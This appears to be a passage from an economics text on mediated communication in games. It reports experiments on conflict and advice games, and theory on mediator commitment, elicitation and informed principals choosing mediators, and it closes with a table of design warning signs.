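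Casella and colleagues tested the conflict game, with θ set at 0.7, on 144 people, mostly students, in 12 sessions. q was 1/2 in half the sessions and 1/3 in the other half. The best mediator hides the opponent's strength when q is 1/2 but cannot when q is 1/3. For q = 1/3, the most peaceful rule gives two weak sides an equal split, gives a mixed pair the 0.7–0.3 division three quarters of the time, and refuses in every other case. It achieves peace with probability 0.78, which is lower than when q is 1/2, even though there are fewer strong sides, because the mediator has to refuse more often to keep weak sides honest.

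Each participant played 20 rounds under each of three arrangements, with a new anonymous opponent and a new type every round. They could report being strong or weak, or stay silent.

- With direct talk, the two players exchanged reports and then each demanded 30, 50 or 70 points out of 100, or walked out.
- With the computer mediator, they reported to a program that followed the most peaceful rule, which stayed on a screen at the front of the room.
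- With a human mediator, another participant heard the reports and proposed a division or refused, without announcing any rule.

The last column of the table shows the equilibrium that the computer's rule was designed to produce.

| | Direct talk | Human mediator | Computer mediator | Best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weak players who reported honestly, q = 1/2** | 31% | 38% | 57% | 100% |
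| **Peace, q = 1/2** | 57% | 50% | 55% | 87.5% |
| **Weak players who reported honestly, q = 1/3** | 30% | 49% | 64% | 100% |
| **Peace, q = 1/3** | 49% | 40% | 46% | 78% |

As the theory predicts, weak players were far more willing to admit weakness to the computer than to their opponents. But peace was no more common with the computer than with direct talk, because mediation produced less peace than it should have in theory. Direct talk produced about as much peace as in the equilibria Casella and colleagues identified for that game, where peace occurs 59 per cent of the time for q = 1/2 and 44 per cent for q = 1/3.

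### Why honesty did not bring peace

With q = 1/2, the extra conflict had two main causes. Some weak players claimed to be strong, which made the computer refuse more often. And strong players who had told the truth rejected more than a third of the equal splits they were offered.

Players could reasonably reject these offers, because the computer's rule has several equilibria. In one, everyone is honest, but strong players always reject an equal split. A strong player who accepted would gain nothing against a strong opponent, who would reject the offer anyway, and would lose by settling with a weak one. The probability of peace is then only 0.56. In other equilibria, players lie to varying degrees and peace is even less likely.

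The best equilibrium is also fragile. A strong player who is offered an equal split accepts only because the opponent is strong with probability exactly 4/7 (0.571). If 5 per cent of weak players claim to be strong, this probability falls to 0.567, and the strong player does better by fighting. Other strong players reason the same way, and the probability of peace drops from 0.875 to about 0.55. Casella and colleagues proved that any dishonesty by either type, however rare, has this effect whenever the best rule hides the opponent's strength, which is the feature that makes the mediator better than talk in theory.

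Participants only partly followed this logic. Strong players accepted just under 60 per cent of equal splits, though they would accept none in any equilibrium with some lying. Casella and colleagues found little evidence that these players were avoiding risk. A more likely explanation is that mistakes reduced payoffs only slightly. Given how the others played, 93 per cent of participants lost less than 5 per cent of their best possible payoff through their choices as strong players, and 64 per cent did so through their choices as weak players.

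Mistakes that lost players little or nothing also explain much of the conflict when q was 1/3. The mediator hides nothing in this case, so a little lying reduces peace only slightly. But a strong player could report being weak and then reject whatever the mediator proposed. This double deviation always leads to a fight, which earns the strong player 70 points against a weak opponent and 35 against a strong one, the same as honesty. Nearly a third of strong players' reports did not reveal their strength. These players lost nothing, but weak opponents who would have received 30 points in a settlement got nothing.

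### Giving up some peace for robustness

Casella and colleagues suggest loosening the rule so that honesty and obedience are strictly better than the alternatives, but they did not test this. The table compares three rules for q = 1/2. Under all of them, two weak sides get an equal split. A mixed pair gets either an equal split or one that gives the strong side 0.7. With two strong sides, the mediator either proposes an equal split or refuses.

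| | Most peaceful rule | Looser rule | No hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chance of an equal split for a mixed pair** | 0.375 | 0.2 | 0 |
| **Chance of an equal split for two strong sides** | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.2 |
| **Peace if strong sides accept equal splits** | 0.875 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| **Peace if strong sides reject equal splits** | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| **Share of weak sides that can lie before strong sides should reject** | None | 1/3 | 3/4 |

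The looser rule lowers the chance of peace by less than five percentage points, and strong sides will still accept equal splits when up to a third of weak sides lie. The equilibrium in which strong sides reject every equal split still exists, but it is less harmful under this rule. However, a weak side gets only 0.42 from honesty, compared with 0.41 from lying, and participants who ignored losses of a few per cent might ignore this one too. A mediator who expects strong sides to reject equal splits should not hide anything.

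### A simpler experiment with a better result

In *Mediated Talk*, Blume, Lai and Lim (2019) tested a mediator in a game much like the advice game. The sender is type s or type t with equal probability, and the receiver chooses left, centre or right. In each pair of payoffs, the sender's comes first.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Type s** | 110, 120 | 10, 0 | 60, 100 |
| **Type t** | 80, 0 | 10, 120 | 130, 90 |

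Without communication the receiver chooses right, and both players average 95. Direct talk cannot improve on this, because type t would get 10 by revealing itself and 80 by passing for type s. The mediator always passes on a report of "t" but replaces half of all reports of "s" with "t". The receiver chooses left after hearing "s" and right after hearing "t", when the probability that the sender is type s is still 1/3. Type t gets 130 by being honest and 105 on average by lying, while type s gets 85 on average by being honest and 60 by lying. In this equilibrium the sender averages 107.5 and the receiver 100.

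The experiment involved 456 students in Hong Kong, who each played 60 rounds in a fixed role with changing partners. Some talked directly and others through the mediator. In the last ten rounds, type t identified itself 75 per cent of the time with the mediator and 12 per cent of the time with direct talk. The rate with direct talk had been 39 per cent early on, but it fell as senders learned that honesty did not benefit them.

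Mediation also raised payoffs. In the last ten rounds, senders averaged 85.75 with the mediator and 80.87 without, and receivers averaged 90.44 and 85.62. But both players would have averaged 95 if receivers had ignored every message and always chosen right. The main problem was that receivers who heard "t" from the mediator chose centre 23 per cent of the time. No belief about the sender can justify this, since at least a third of the senders behind a "t" are type s. Choosing centre would make sense if the message had come directly from the sender, and Blume and colleagues estimate that about a fifth of participants played as if there were no mediator.

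One reason for the better result may be that this mediator gave the receiver a stronger incentive to follow its messages than was strictly necessary. The best mediator would replace only 30 per cent of "s" reports, which would raise the receiver's average from 100 to 102 but leave a receiver who heard "t" indifferent between centre and right. Blume and colleagues chose a higher rate to avoid this. The task was also easier because, as in the advice game, nobody could both lie and disobey.

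The wording of the messages can also affect whether mediation helps, although in equilibrium theory the choice of labels makes no difference. In *Mediated talk*, the published version of the experiment, Blume, Lai and Lim (2023) found that mediation helped with several sets of messages whose ordinary meaning fitted the mediator's rule, but not with a set whose meaning didn't.

Other experiments suggest that many people respond to a mediator but some overlook the rule. *Mediated Talk* (2024), an encyclopedia entry by Blume, Lai and Lim, reports that Sylvain Chassang and Christian Zehnder found that a mediator improved the flow of information from whistleblowers in an organisation. Guillaume Fréchette, Alessandro Lizzeri and Jacopo Perego let senders commit to a rule for their messages, and found that some were "commitment blind", acting as if they had not committed to anything.

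### Mediators who will not refuse

In the conflict game, the mediator has to be willing to cause a war. When both sides report that they are strong, each would accept an equal split if it expected the other to accept, because fighting gives each only 0.35. A mediator who wants peace will therefore be tempted to propose an equal split every time.

If the sides expect this, weak sides will no longer report honestly. With q = 1/2, a weak side could safely claim to be strong if it were sure of an equal split against strong opponents. To keep it honest, the mediator would always have to offer mixed pairs an equal split too. But then a strong side would learn nothing about its opponent from the offer. It would still believe the opponent was strong with probability 1/2, and it would refuse, because it accepts an equal split only if that probability is at least 4/7.

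Casella and colleagues proved that if the mediator cannot commit to walking away, any equilibrium with honest reports produces less peace than the best rule, except when q = 2θ − 1. Hörner and colleagues say such a mediator may do no better than direct talk. They argue that real mediators often recognise the value of being able to walk away, and a professional with a reputation to protect may be able to make the threat believable.

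The human mediators in the experiment were anonymous, so they could not build a reputation. Casella and colleagues gave them a reason to refuse by paying them 60 points if both players accepted a proposal, 20 if either rejected it, and 40 for refusing to mediate. When q = 1/2 and both players reported being strong, the human mediators refused 36 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent under the computer's rule. When q = 1/3, the computer always refused after such reports, but the human mediators favoured proposing a settlement even more clearly. Human mediation led to the least peace for both values of q.

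Sometimes the person who needs the information can make the commitment instead. *Bayesian Elicitation* (Whitmeyer, 2020) gives the example of an executive deciding whether to close a branch that is viable with probability 2/3. The branch manager knows whether it is viable and wants it to stay open either way, but prefers to invest in new equipment only if the branch is viable. If the executive observes the manager's investments directly, the manager acts the same way in both cases, so the executive decides correctly 2/3 of the time. Suppose the executive instead relies on a middle manager who always reports "fine" after an investment, and reports "fine" or "bad" with equal probability if there was none. The branch manager is then willing to invest only if the branch is viable, and the executive decides correctly 5/6 of the time.

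Whitmeyer proved that when the receiver has two actions and doesn't care about the sender's message for its own sake, choosing what to see works as well as committing to a decision rule, so the executive has to commit only to not looking. This is consistent with the finding that a mediator cannot help a receiver with two actions in cheap talk, because the manager's message here is an investment, which has a cost if it is the wrong one.

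### Mediators chosen by an informed party

A company that runs a platform or a government that proposes a mediator often has private information. In *Informed communication equilibrium*, Koessler and Skreta (2026) asked which communication equilibria survive if one player, the principal, chooses the mediator's rule after learning their own type.

The principal's choice of mediation rule may reveal their type. It reveals nothing if all types choose the same rule, and Myerson showed in 1983 that considering only such choices excludes no equilibrium outcomes. But every type must then prefer the common rule to any other, given what the players would infer from a different choice.

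Koessler and Skreta show that a communication equilibrium survives the principal's choice of mediator exactly when, for some belief about the principal's type, the game without communication has an equilibrium in which no type of the principal does better than with the original mediator. The condition is necessary because the principal can always choose a mediator who tells the players nothing. It is sufficient because players can respond to any unexpected mediator by ignoring the advice and playing the equilibrium of the game without communication.

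In the advice game, every communication equilibrium passes this test. If the sender proposed an unexpected mediator, the receiver could take it as a sign of type B and play z, the worst action for both types. The conflict game passes for a similar reason, since the two sides can always fight. In games where only the sender is informed, nothing is lost if the receiver chooses the mediator or if the sender's payoff does not depend on their type.

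The test can fail when players have no response that is bad for every type. In one of Koessler and Skreta's examples, a promoter of type 1 or type 2 advises three potential users of a new technology. Type 1, which has probability 3/4, normally earns 3 if the first user adopts the technology. Type 2 normally earns 1 if that user does not. The best mediator for the promoter gives each user different advice. Type 1 then earns 1 on average and type 2 earns 0, so the overall average is 3/4. The promoter is honest because a lie could lead to combinations of adopters that are bad for the type that lied.

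This works if the promoter signs up before learning their type. If they sign up afterwards, type 2 would get nothing from the mediator and would be tempted to stay silent. The users could deter type 2 only by holding a belief that led the first user to adopt, but type 1 could then get as much as 3 by staying silent and would do so, so no belief deters both types. The only remaining outcome gives type 1 nothing and type 2 a payoff of 1, which lowers the promoter's average payoff from 3/4 to 1/4.

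Koessler and Skreta assume that players can communicate only through the chosen mediator. This assumption is reasonable for a platform that controls all messages, but less so for diplomats who can telephone each other.

### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|
| A player is exactly indifferent about reporting honestly or following some recommendation | Change the probabilities until honesty and obedience are clearly better, and accept a slightly worse best case |
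| The same rule has another equilibrium with a much worse outcome | No general remedy. Compare rules by their bad equilibria as well as their best one |
| A lie costs the liar almost nothing but harms others | Make honesty pay more. If that is impossible, expect such lies to be common |
| Players respond to the mediator's messages as if they came straight from the other player | Use messages whose ordinary meaning fits the rule, and let players practise |
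| The mediator must sometimes refuse to help but is judged by the number of agreements | Use a program or a mediator with a reputation to protect, and pay for justified refusals |
| Each side's secret affects only its own cost of fighting | Find a mediator with independent information |
| The party choosing the mediator already knows their type | Have them choose before they learn it, or let an uninformed party choose. Otherwise compare each type's payoff with silence |
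| Players can talk outside the mediator, or act as a group | Control the other channels if possible, or use a rule that is proof against deviations by groups |
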